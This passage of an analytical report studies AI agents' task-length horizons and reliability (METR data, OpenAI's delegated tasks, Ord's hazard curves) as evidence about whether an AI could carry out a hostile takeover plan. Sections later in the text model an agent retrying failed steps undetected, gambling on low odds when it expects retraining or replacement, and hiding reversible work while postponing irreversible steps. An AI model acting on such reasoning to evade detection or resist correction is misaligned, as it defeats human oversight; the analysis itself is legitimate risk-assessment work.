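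A stricter standard can shorten a horizon a great deal. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 80 per cent of tasks of a certain length, but maintainers would merge only half of that passing code, so its real success rate is 40 per cent. On METR's average curve, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, that drop is equivalent to making the tasks eight times longer. If maintainers rejected half of the passing code at every length, the agent's success rate could never exceed 50 per cent, and it would have no ordinary 50 per cent horizon.

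Some of the maintainers' objections would not matter in a hostile plan, because a program for breaking into a server doesn't need good documentation or a consistent style. But it does have to work on a system that its author may never have been able to test it on, and passing a fixed set of tests is weak evidence that it will. The right standard for such code is probably somewhere between the two that METR compared.

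### METR's November 2026 suite

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues introduced a suite with much longer software tasks and some open-ended tasks that no program can grade.

At METR's earlier rates of pay, paying one person to attempt a 40-hour task would cost $2,000 to $4,000 before any bonus, and many people would fail. For the longest tasks, METR mostly estimated the human times instead of measuring them, so Witkin's objection that the times for long tasks are overstated also applies to the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports.

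The open-ended tasks test judgement, which matters for METR's question of how far AI can take over AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The results on evaluation design seem to conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet it also reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal gives the same two facts, but describes the designs as not good enough for METR to use.

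Both statements could be true if the bar is a minimum standard of quality and a useful design must do more than meet it. A competent design might still test something METR already measures, or need so much repair that starting again would be quicker. On that reading, the models have improved considerably in a year but have not yet produced anything METR wants to use. The result should not be cited as proof either way on whether AI can design evaluations.

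METR has too few judgement tasks to calculate a horizon for them. It can show that models improved on these tasks between 2025 and 2026, but not whether they improved as fast as they did on software, which is the comparison that matters most for extending the trend to adversarial plans. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects such trends to remain difficult to establish, and told MIT Technology Review that judgement tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the poor results.

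### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

AI companies can measure something closer to real work by recording what happens when their own staff give tasks to agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

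Two months later, in November, OpenAI published success rates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It reported that its agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

The results varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). If the two kinds of task were equally long, this gap would correspond to a 16-fold difference in horizon on METR's average curve, within one company and one broad field. The overall 46 per cent therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks that researchers delegate.

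The table below compares these results with those from the benchmarks.

| Kind of work | AI system | Human time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OSWorld, cleaned-up version | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 2 minutes (median) | 83.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6 hours (median) | 20.6% |
| Research tasks delegated at OpenAI | OpenAI's agents, October 2026 | 2 to 4 hours | 46% |
| METR's November 2026 suite | GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | about half |

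The 50 per cent horizon was about three hours on work delegated to OpenAI's agents and about 40 hours on METR's suite, roughly a 13-fold difference. But the two human times may not be comparable, because METR's are for newcomers, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the company's code. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, three hours of a researcher's work would take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, and the gap would largely disappear.

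That ratio comes from a handful of repairs at a different organization, so it is only a rough guide. Still, the gap between 3 and 40 hours is weak evidence that agents do badly outside benchmarks, because most of it could come from differences in how people count the hours.

### Naam's thirtyfold gap

The writer and investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same data. Naam used OpenAI's results, and similar ones from Google, to find the length of task at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. This was about 9 minutes for Google and about 12 for OpenAI, or 16 after an adjustment that Faisal mentions. Naam estimated that the same models' horizons on METR's chart would be 33 times longer than the real-work horizon for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario forecast a horizon more than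 110 times longer than the real-work horizon for either company.

Naam thinks this is because benchmark makers favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out most of the mess of real work. Naam praises METR's efforts to fix the problem and does not accuse it of bad faith, but argues that forecasters should switch to real-world data now that companies publish it.

#### The benchmark side of the ratio

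Naam's estimates come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not directly from METR's measurements. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score, which forecasters convert into a METR horizon. Some critics replied that the ECI may be the wrong measure.

The conversion looks reasonable for the ratios of 33 and 41. They imply 80 per cent horizons of six to nine hours, close to the seven to ten hours obtained by dividing METR's newest figure of about 40 hours by the usual factor of four to six.

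The conversion looks less reasonable for Naam's second comparison, which set the companies' results against the best model available on 1 September. It gives that model an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That horizon is about three or four times as long as METR's own results suggest, so the ratios above 100 probably overstate the gap.

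Another reply was that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of both companies. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's newest rate, and no public evidence suggests that Anthropic leads by that much.

#### Impossible tasks

Some tasks that people delegate cannot be done. The data may not exist, the agent may lack permission to use a system, or the idea may be wrong. Benchmark makers look for such tasks and remove them, as XLANG Lab did after having two people attempt every task in OSWorld 2.0. A researcher who delegates a task often does not know whether it is possible.

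Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80 per cent horizon. If one task in eight is impossible, an agent has to succeed at about 91 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. On METR's average curve, that makes the 80 per cent horizon about three times shorter, which would reduce Naam's gap from 33-fold to about 11-fold. If one task in five is impossible, no agent can exceed 80 per cent overall, and the horizon falls to zero however capable the agent is.

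OpenAI's results fit this explanation. On METR's suite the 50 per cent horizon is four to six times longer than the 80 per cent one, while at OpenAI it is more than ten times longer, at about three hours compared with 12 or 16 minutes. If one task in eight were impossible, METR's curve would give a ratio of about 11. But a mixture of easy and hard kinds of work, which OpenAI's agents clearly face, could produce a similar ratio. The difference matters because failing impossible tasks would not be evidence about the agents' ability, whereas failing a large group of short tasks that people can do would be a real weakness.

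Real work includes impossible tasks, and a good employee quickly finds out that a task cannot be done and says so. An agent fails if it spends hours on such a task or reports success, but few benchmarks would detect this failure.

#### Selected tasks and different definitions of success

Both sets of tasks in Naam's comparison are selected, so neither is a fair sample of all research work. Kwa writes in the note for METR that benchmark makers mostly choose tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within a year or two. These are the kind of tasks that models are getting better at. Researchers at OpenAI delegate whatever they think is worth delegating. They may keep the easiest jobs because explaining them takes longer than doing them, or keep the hardest because they don't trust the agent.

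The two measurements also define success differently. METR's programs accept any result that passes their automated checks, whereas a researcher decides whether the work is usable. Maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench Verified solutions suggest that this difference alone could shorten a horizon eightfold. The difference in how long insiders and newcomers take could account for another factor of 5 to 18. Together with impossible tasks, these differences would more than explain a 33-fold gap.

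Only some of them count against Naam. If a horizon shrinks because people judge whether the work is usable, the longer horizon was a poor guide to usable work, which is what Naam claims. Impossible tasks and the insiders' head start are better objections, because they would make the horizon on real work look short even if the agents were as capable as METR's chart suggests. So Naam is right that a METR horizon shouldn't be read as the length of task a company can safely hand over, and METR itself has warned against reading it that way. But the data do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

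#### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Most of the objections do not address this. A constant share of impossible tasks divides the horizon by the same factor every month, as does a constant difference between insiders' and newcomers' times, so neither changes the growth rate.

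According to Faisal, Naam argues that the gap has roughly tripled since June. METR's trend cannot explain all of that. Even if OpenAI's horizon had not grown between June and October, a benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have widened the gap only about twofold. The rest must come from a comparison curve that rises faster than METR's measurements, such as the *AI 2027* forecast.

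Measured growth could also slow if researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, because success rates would then rise more slowly than ability. OpenAI's September report describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often.

OpenAI's own figures show little sign of slow growth at the 50 per cent level. On METR's average curve, the rise from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October is equivalent to 1.7 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one about every four months, which is close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. Naam found slow growth at the 80 per cent level, where the result depends on short tasks. The agents seem to be getting much better at work that takes people several hours, but they still fail at a minority of jobs that take people 15 minutes.

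## What does a 50 per cent success rate say about a plan with one attempt?

An agent that fails one short job in five can still be useful at OpenAI, because a researcher can discard the bad result and ask again. A plan that people are trying to stop may allow no second attempt. For such a plan, the length of task that a system completes 90 or 99 per cent of the time matters more than the length it completes half the time. METR publishes no horizon for success rates above 80 per cent, so estimating one means extending a curve beyond the data, and the estimate depends heavily on which curve is used.

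### Ord's half-life model

The simplest curve comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, took it from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. The model assumes a constant hazard: in every minute of a task, measured in human time, the agent runs the same small risk of a fatal error, however much it has already done. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the agent's 50 per cent horizon, T50, is its half-life. The chance of success on a task of length t is

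S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability q is

Tq = T50 × log₂(1/q)

On this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing one day's work therefore has a 25 per cent chance of finishing two days' work. Ord uses this to explain why a system with a one-day horizon does not get a two-day horizon by doing a day's work twice.

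Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number per system instead of two. One would expect a constant hazard if a long task is a series of steps that must all succeed and the agent rarely recovers from a mistake. Ord treats the good fit as indirect evidence for this explanation.

METR's logistic curve gives a different horizon at high reliability:

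Tq = T50 × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

In the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found, the 50 per cent horizon is five times the 80 per cent horizon. This gives 4^(1/β) = 5, so 1/β is about 1.16. The table applies both formulas to a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR considers measurable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve with a fivefold gap |
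|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 12 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 15 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4.6 min |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 19 seconds |

For a system with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, like the newest ones, every entry is 2.5 times as long. Its 99 per cent horizon would be about 35 minutes with a constant hazard and 12 minutes on the logistic curve.

If horizons at every success rate grow at the same speed, low reliability only delays when a system can do a given task dependably. Ord calculated that, with the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, the 99 per cent horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50 per cent horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is a little under two years if the hazard is constant and a little over two years on the logistic curve.

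### Measured 80 per cent horizons

If the hazard is constant, the 50 per cent horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80 per cent one. METR's figures show a wider gap, especially for recent models. The GPT-5 figures below are METR's, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. The 42-minute figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from a METR researcher who was fairly sure that the data point under discussion was for that model.

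| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | a little over 1 h | about 10 |

The first two rows use METR's original suite and the last two use the larger one, so part of the increase may come from the change of tasks. The fitting method also contributes. A strong model's few failures on very short tasks flatten the logistic curve, which lengthens the 50 per cent horizon and shortens the 80 per cent one. When Barry counted every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success in the research note for METR (2026), the 80 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 almost doubled, to more than two hours, and the ratio fell to between four and five.

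Those failures on short tasks still matter for a plan with one attempt, because a long plan contains many easy steps. An agent that occasionally fails an easy step for no obvious reason is less reliable than its record on hard tasks suggests.

Moss argued in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80 per cent horizons are about ten times too long. The argument depends on a distinction between typical and marginal horizons. A model's typical horizon is the task length at which it has an 80 per cent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. Its marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80 per cent chance of completing a task drawn at random from all those of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet,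 Moss's model gives a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15.

METR researchers replied that their method is already close to the marginal one. They fit the curve to all runs on all tasks, so variation in difficulty makes the curve flatter and shortens the 80 per cent horizon. Moss accepted that METR's figure is not the typical horizon but doubted that it is the marginal one. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also using the marginal definition, and got 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that Moss's estimates were so short because they included tasks whose lengths METR had only guessed. A bad guess makes a task look unusually hard or easy for its length.

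The marginal horizon is the right one for judging an unfamiliar plan, because nobody knows in advance whether the plan is unusually hard for its length. But estimates range from a tenth of METR's figure to double it, so even the 80 per cent horizon is only a rough guide.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant hazard. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k for how the hazard changes:

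S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. For every AI system, the best fit had k below 1, typically around 0.6. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. For people, k was about 0.37, so people with the same 50 per cent horizon as an AI system would do better than it on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

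For a given 50 per cent horizon, a falling hazard makes the 99 per cent horizon shorter, because more of the risk comes at the start, where even short tasks are exposed to it. With k at 0.6 and a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, the 99 per cent horizon is about 50 seconds. The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but in one of Ord's examples the Weibull's 99 per cent horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but calls 99 per cent horizons "deeply uncertain".

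Ord had already pointed out a flaw in the inference that the hazard falls within a task, in a footnote to the 2025 paper. METR's curve compares different tasks, and some are harder per minute than others. Suppose that, for some agent, half the tasks of every length have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours. The agent succeeds on 73 per cent of one-hour tasks and 36 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Someone who assumed a constant hazard based on the first figure would predict 8 per cent for the eight-hour tasks, and might conclude from the higher actual rate that the hazard falls. But the hazard is constant on every individual task. The agent does better than predicted because nearly all the eight-hour tasks it completes are of the easier kind.

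*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if the 50 per cent horizon is more than four times the 80 per cent horizon, as it is for most recent models, a logistic curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. More data of the same kind would not show which of these is happening.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard rises during a task. If the hazard on each task is constant, the chance that two independent runs both succeed on tasks of length t equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks of length 2t. If the hazard rises, the matching length is less than 2t. In METR's data for the strongest models, Zhao found that the matching length was typically about 1.4t on the newer suite and 1.3t on the older one, which suggests a rising hazard. But when Zhao used only the tasks in the newer suite that METR had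 timed people doing, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten strongest models.

Even a clear result would also depend on the opening steps of a long task being no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving the open model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps opened a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger effect at 48 and 96 steps. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the instructions.

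These results show that the assumption can fail, but they come from arithmetic exercises on two small models and do not prove that METR's long tasks are harder at the start than later on. Nobody can yet tell from METR's data whether an agent halfway through a long plan has passed the riskiest part.

### Why METR cannot measure a 99 per cent horizon

Kwa and colleagues thought their data were too limited to measure even a 95 per cent horizon with confidence. In a later note for METR, Kwa estimated that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. So many are needed because a system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tasks without a failure. It would therefore take a perfect score on about 300 tasks to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's success rate is above 99 per cent. The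 Time Horizon 1.1 suite has only 228 tasks across all lengths.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2 per cent of them had faulty instructions or scoring, every system's 99 per cent horizon would fall to zero. Impossible tasks can do the same to an 80 per cent horizon. Most of the relevant tasks would at present be very short, and METR notes that short tasks are harder to design and that people's times on them are harder to measure reliably.

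The 80 per cent horizon has a milder form of the same weakness. METR fits each system's curve with only two numbers, so results on harder tasks partly determine the top of the curve. Kwa points out that a system's 80 per cent horizon can fall when the system improves on hard tasks, those it completes about 20 per cent of the time.

Success rates may also have a ceiling that doesn't depend on task length. Barry tried a version of the curve in which success never exceeds 99.5 per cent, because research suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. An agent that randomly failed one task in 50, however short the tasks, would have no 99 per cent horizon.

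### Tasks that always succeed or always fail

A 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, and a system's chance on each task can be far from even. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. Across all the systems and tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. That figure would have been only about 60 per cent if runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right chance of success for each task.

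Zhao reports a related finding by Merlet Echavarría, who measured the task length at which four runs in a row all succeed half the time. The ordinary 50 per cent horizon was only about 2.4 times as long. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, succeeding four times in a row half the time would require an 84 per cent success rate on each run. On a logistic curve with a fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, the ordinary horizon would then be about seven times as long.

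For a single plan, the 50 per cent figure largely reflects an observer's uncertainty. The system may complete that plan almost every time or almost never, and an observer cannot tell which from the time horizon. Running METR's suite more times would not help, because the plan is not in the suite.

A system that could tell which tasks it can solve would be more dangerous than its time horizon suggests. If GPT-5 could recognize the third of tasks that it always solves and attempted only those, it would never fail, even though its average on tasks of that length is about 50 per cent. METR does not test whether systems can choose their tasks this way. Risk assessors should not treat a hostile plan as a random draw from all plans of the same length, because the planner will choose one that seems likely to work.

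### Plans with several stages

Suppose a plan has ten stages, each a task at the system's 50 per cent horizon. If the stages succeed or fail independently, and any failure ends the plan, the chance of completing it is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. With an 80 per cent chance of success at each stage, it rises to 11 per cent, and with 90 per cent, to 35 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of completing the plan requires about 99 per cent at every stage.

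If a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and a constant hazard, it can complete a stage with 99 per cent reliability only if the stage contains no more than 14 minutes of human work. All ten stages would then contain less than two and a half hours of human work, compared with 160 hours if each stage were as long as the horizon.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is too low if success at different stages is correlated. Suppose all ten stages need the same kind of skill, and there are three equally likely cases: the system always succeeds at such work, succeeds half the time, or never succeeds. Each stage alone still has a 50 per cent chance of success, but the chance of completing all ten is about one in three. If the plan needed ten unrelated skills, such as programming, forgery and persuasion, the chance would be closer to one in a thousand. The calculation leaves out errors that can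 build up within a stage as an agent carries out many steps.

The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot repeat a failed stage. If it could make up to seven independent attempts at each stage, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, it would complete all ten stages 92 per cent of the time. Whether a 50 per cent horizon is enough for a long plan therefore depends mostly on whether the agent can try again after a failure.

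### How detection limits second attempts

A failed attempt does not always expose the plan. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that opponents detect a failed one and put an end to the plan. If nobody notices the failure, the agent is back where it started and can try again. Its chance P of eventually succeeding before detection therefore satisfies

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

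which gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The odds of eventual success are the odds of success on one attempt divided by d. If opponents notice only one failure in a hundred, retrying multiplies the odds by a hundred.

The middle column of the table applies the formula to an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success. The last column uses the same average success rate but makes failures highly correlated: 5 per cent of plans always work for this system, 10 per cent work half the time, and 85 per cent never work.

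| Chance that a failure is detected | Eventual success, independent attempts | Eventual success, correlated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% | 12% |
| 20% | 36% | 13% |
| 10% | 53% | 14% |
| 5% | 69% | 15% |
| 1% | 92% | 15% |

If detection is poor, a system can try again after a failure, which makes an unlikely success probable as long as the attempts are independent. Retrying hardly helps if the attempts are correlated, because most failures then come from plans that would fail however often the system repeated them. The unanimous runs in METR's data suggest that repeated attempts by today's systems are strongly correlated. Running many copies of one model does not solve this, since the copies are likely to share the same blind spots.

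However, each of METR's repeated runs starts from scratch. An agent that remembered its last attempt could work out what went wrong and try something else, so it might succeed more often on later attempts than the agents in METR's runs did. Opponents who detect a failed attempt can also learn from it, even when detecting it doesn't let them stop the plan.

Detection matters even more in a plan with several stages. In the ten-stage plan, each attempt at a stage has a 50 per cent chance of success. If attempts are independent and detection at any stage ends the whole plan, the plan succeeds about 90 per cent of the time when opponents detect 1 per cent of failures. It succeeds 39 per cent of the time when they detect 10 per cent of failures, and less than 2 per cent of the time when they detect 50 per cent.

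In practice, d would vary from stage to stage. An agent looking for a flaw in a copy of some software on its own computer can fail hundreds of times without anyone knowing, but it may get only one chance to use the flaw against a guarded system. If eight of the ten stages allow unlimited private attempts and the other two allow one attempt each, the plan's chance of success is about one in four rather than one in a thousand. The agent needs high reliability only in the exposed stages, which may be a small part of the work.

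### The odds at which an agent might try

The reliability a plan needs in order to succeed is a separate matter from the odds at which an agent would attempt it. An agent that weighs outcomes by their probability would try when

p > (N − F) / (W − F)

where W is the value it places on success, F the value it places on failure, and N the value of not trying. Suppose success is worth 100 to it and failure 0. If leaving things as they are is worth 90, it should wait for a 90 per cent chance. If it expects its developer to retrain or replace it soon, so that leaving things as they are is worth only 5, a 5 per cent chance is enough.

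Waiting can be better than either choice. If abilities double every few months, an agent with a 10 per cent chance today might expect much better odds next year. But the more capable agent may be a successor with different aims, and security may improve too. An agent can also misjudge its chances and try a plan that is almost certain to fail.

An attempt to seize power would be a grave danger even with a 5 per cent chance of success, and a failed attempt could still do great harm. A low 99 per cent horizon therefore gives some reassurance that a complicated plan would fail, but much less reassurance that no system will try one.

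The choice of curve also matters when the odds are low. If we assume, generously, that software horizons apply to the illustrative takeover, a system with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would be attempting a plan that amounts to 2,000 hours of work. The logistic curve with a fivefold gap gives it a 3 per cent chance of success, the Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives about 1 in 1,400, and a constant hazard gives less than one in a quadrillion. An agent willing to gamble at 3 per cent would be ready to act now if the first curve were right, and would have no reason to try if the third were. METR's data can't show which curve is right, because they contain no tasks anywhere near 2,000 hours long.

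## What does task length leave out about the structure of a plan?

In the curves that METR and Ord fit, length is the only property of a task that affects the chance of success. But two plans that take people equally long can differ in structure, and some structures leave much less room for mistakes than others.

### Depth, branching and dead ends

A plan's depth is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Its branching is the number of options open at each step. A dead end is a situation from which no sequence of actions can reach the goal. An irreversible commitment is an action that the agent cannot undo and that rules out other courses of action.

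Researchers in automated planning define these ideas formally. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) describes a planning task as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state s₀, a set of goal states G and a function γ. γ(s, a) is the state that action a produces in state s, and it is undefined if a is impossible there. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state is in G.

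The branching at a state s is the number of actions possible in s. The state is a dead end if no sequence of actions leads from it to the goal G. An action is irreversible if no sequence of actions leads back to the state before it. An irreversible action can still be the right one, such as signing a lease on a good flat even though it rules out other flats.

Outside a formal model, it is harder to know what an agent can undo. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring a situation exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. An agent can delete a public message, but people who read it may remember it. Restoring a file from a saved copy can also erase what a colleague has added since.

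Waghmare and Sufi gave draft ratings to 536 tools that AI agents use. They put 333 in the most harmless class, for tools that only read information, and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with an AI assistant, 67 tools were rated less reversible than before and only six more reversible.

Two jobs might each take a skilled person eight hours. In one, a programmer ports a software library to another language, with tests for every module. In the other, a negotiator seeks a contract with a supplier who will consider only one binding offer.

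| | Porting the library | Negotiating the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Some modules need others, but the programmer can do many in any order | The offer depends on everything the negotiator has learned |
| Branching | Many ways to write each module, most of which work | Many combinations of price, dates and penalties, few of which suit both sides |
| Dead ends | Almost none, because the programmer can rewrite a module that fails | A rejected offer ends the negotiation |
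| Irreversible commitments | None before release | The offer |

A programmer porting a library can make twenty mistakes and still finish on time, so an AI system that reliably ports libraries has shown that it can find and repair its errors. That ability is little help in a negotiation, where a single mistake in a binding offer can lose the contract.

### How much a reset is worth

Suppose a plan has ten commitments with three options at each, which makes 3^10, or 59,049, possible paths. If only one option at each commitment is right and the agent has to guess, the number of tries it needs depends on when it learns of a mistake and whether it can go back.

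| When the agent learns of a mistake | Can it go back? | Tries needed at worst |
|---|---|---|
| After each commitment | Yes | 30 |
| After every fifth commitment | Yes | 486 |
| Only at the end | Yes | 59,049 |
| At any point | No | It gets one try, with a 1 in 59,049 chance |

If a plan has ten commitments with three options each, an agent that can test and undo each commitment separately needs at most 30 tries, instead of having to search 59,049 paths. Programmers usually work this way, running tests after each change and keeping the earlier version. Being able to go back helps much less if the agent learns of a mistake late, because it can't tell which commitment was wrong.

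Blind guessing is the worst case, because planners rule out bad options by thinking ahead and most plans can succeed in more than one way. If two of the three options work at each of the ten commitments, 1,024 paths succeed, and a blind guess succeeds 1.7 per cent of the time. Hidden information and opponents make planning harder by adding branches, since the planner has to allow for facts it cannot see and for other people's moves.

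*Revisable by Design* (2026) examines agents that receive new instructions partway through a task. If an agent has already taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, a better model or planner cannot remove the resulting loss. Developers can reduce such losses only by changing the tools or postponing irreversible steps. An AI system with a hostile plan could likewise do its private, reversible work first and take irreversible steps as late as possible.

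### Long chains of simple steps

In 2025 several groups of researchers tried to separate a task's length from its other sources of difficulty. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. The models received one word at a time, looked up its number and added that to a running total. They were given all the knowledge they needed and did not have to make any choices.

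Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns its total was wrong more than half the time. This was partly because models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained some. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

Ord's constant hazard can also apply to each step of a task. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time then has a 50 per cent horizon of 69 steps, which rises to 693 steps at 99.9 per cent accuracy. Sinha and colleagues use this relationship to show that accuracy gains too small to notice on a short test can multiply the length of task a model can finish.

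They also measured how many numbers a model could add in one go with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a person needs five seconds to look up and add each number, GPT-5's list would take about three hours. Its 80 per cent horizon on METR's tasks was 25 minutes. By this rough estimate, GPT-5 could complete work that takes a person about seven times as long when the work involved no choices.

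Sinha and colleagues warn that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks, which offer many possible actions at each step. The steps in their task also depend on each other less than they appear to, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups.

### The dispute over puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. They used four puzzles that they could make larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.

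The number of moves a puzzle required did not explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures. The model almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. It made about 100 correct moves before its first error in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, compared with about four in River Crossing.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but someone who knows the method never has to choose between them, so Lawsen gives it a branching factor of one. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-seat boat, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted those cases as failures. When Lawsen asked models for a program instead of a list of moves, they usually solved the Tower of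 Hanoi with 15 disks.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases but noted that most models already failed with three pairs. They also denied that models had run out of room to write their answers. In the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first error came at around move 40.

The researchers doubted that branching explained the difference between the puzzles, because an 11-move River Crossing puzzle has a far smaller search space than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi. They suspected instead that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. The two explanations overlap, since a solver who has learned a method has fewer real choices to make. Branching depends on the solver as well as the task, so a job that requires a person to search may be routine for an AI system trained on similar jobs, and vice versa.

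*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro, supports the view that length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which took up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of moves work. Length still mattered in the Tower of Hanoi, where the model failed at around eight disks even when it had to give only a few moves at a time.

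Later in 2025 a different set-up almost removed that limit. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system asks for each move separately and samples answers until one is k votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, the right one wins with probability

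p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With 99 per cent accuracy, the chance of getting every move right rises from about 34 per cent with a lead of three votes to about 99 per cent with a lead of four.

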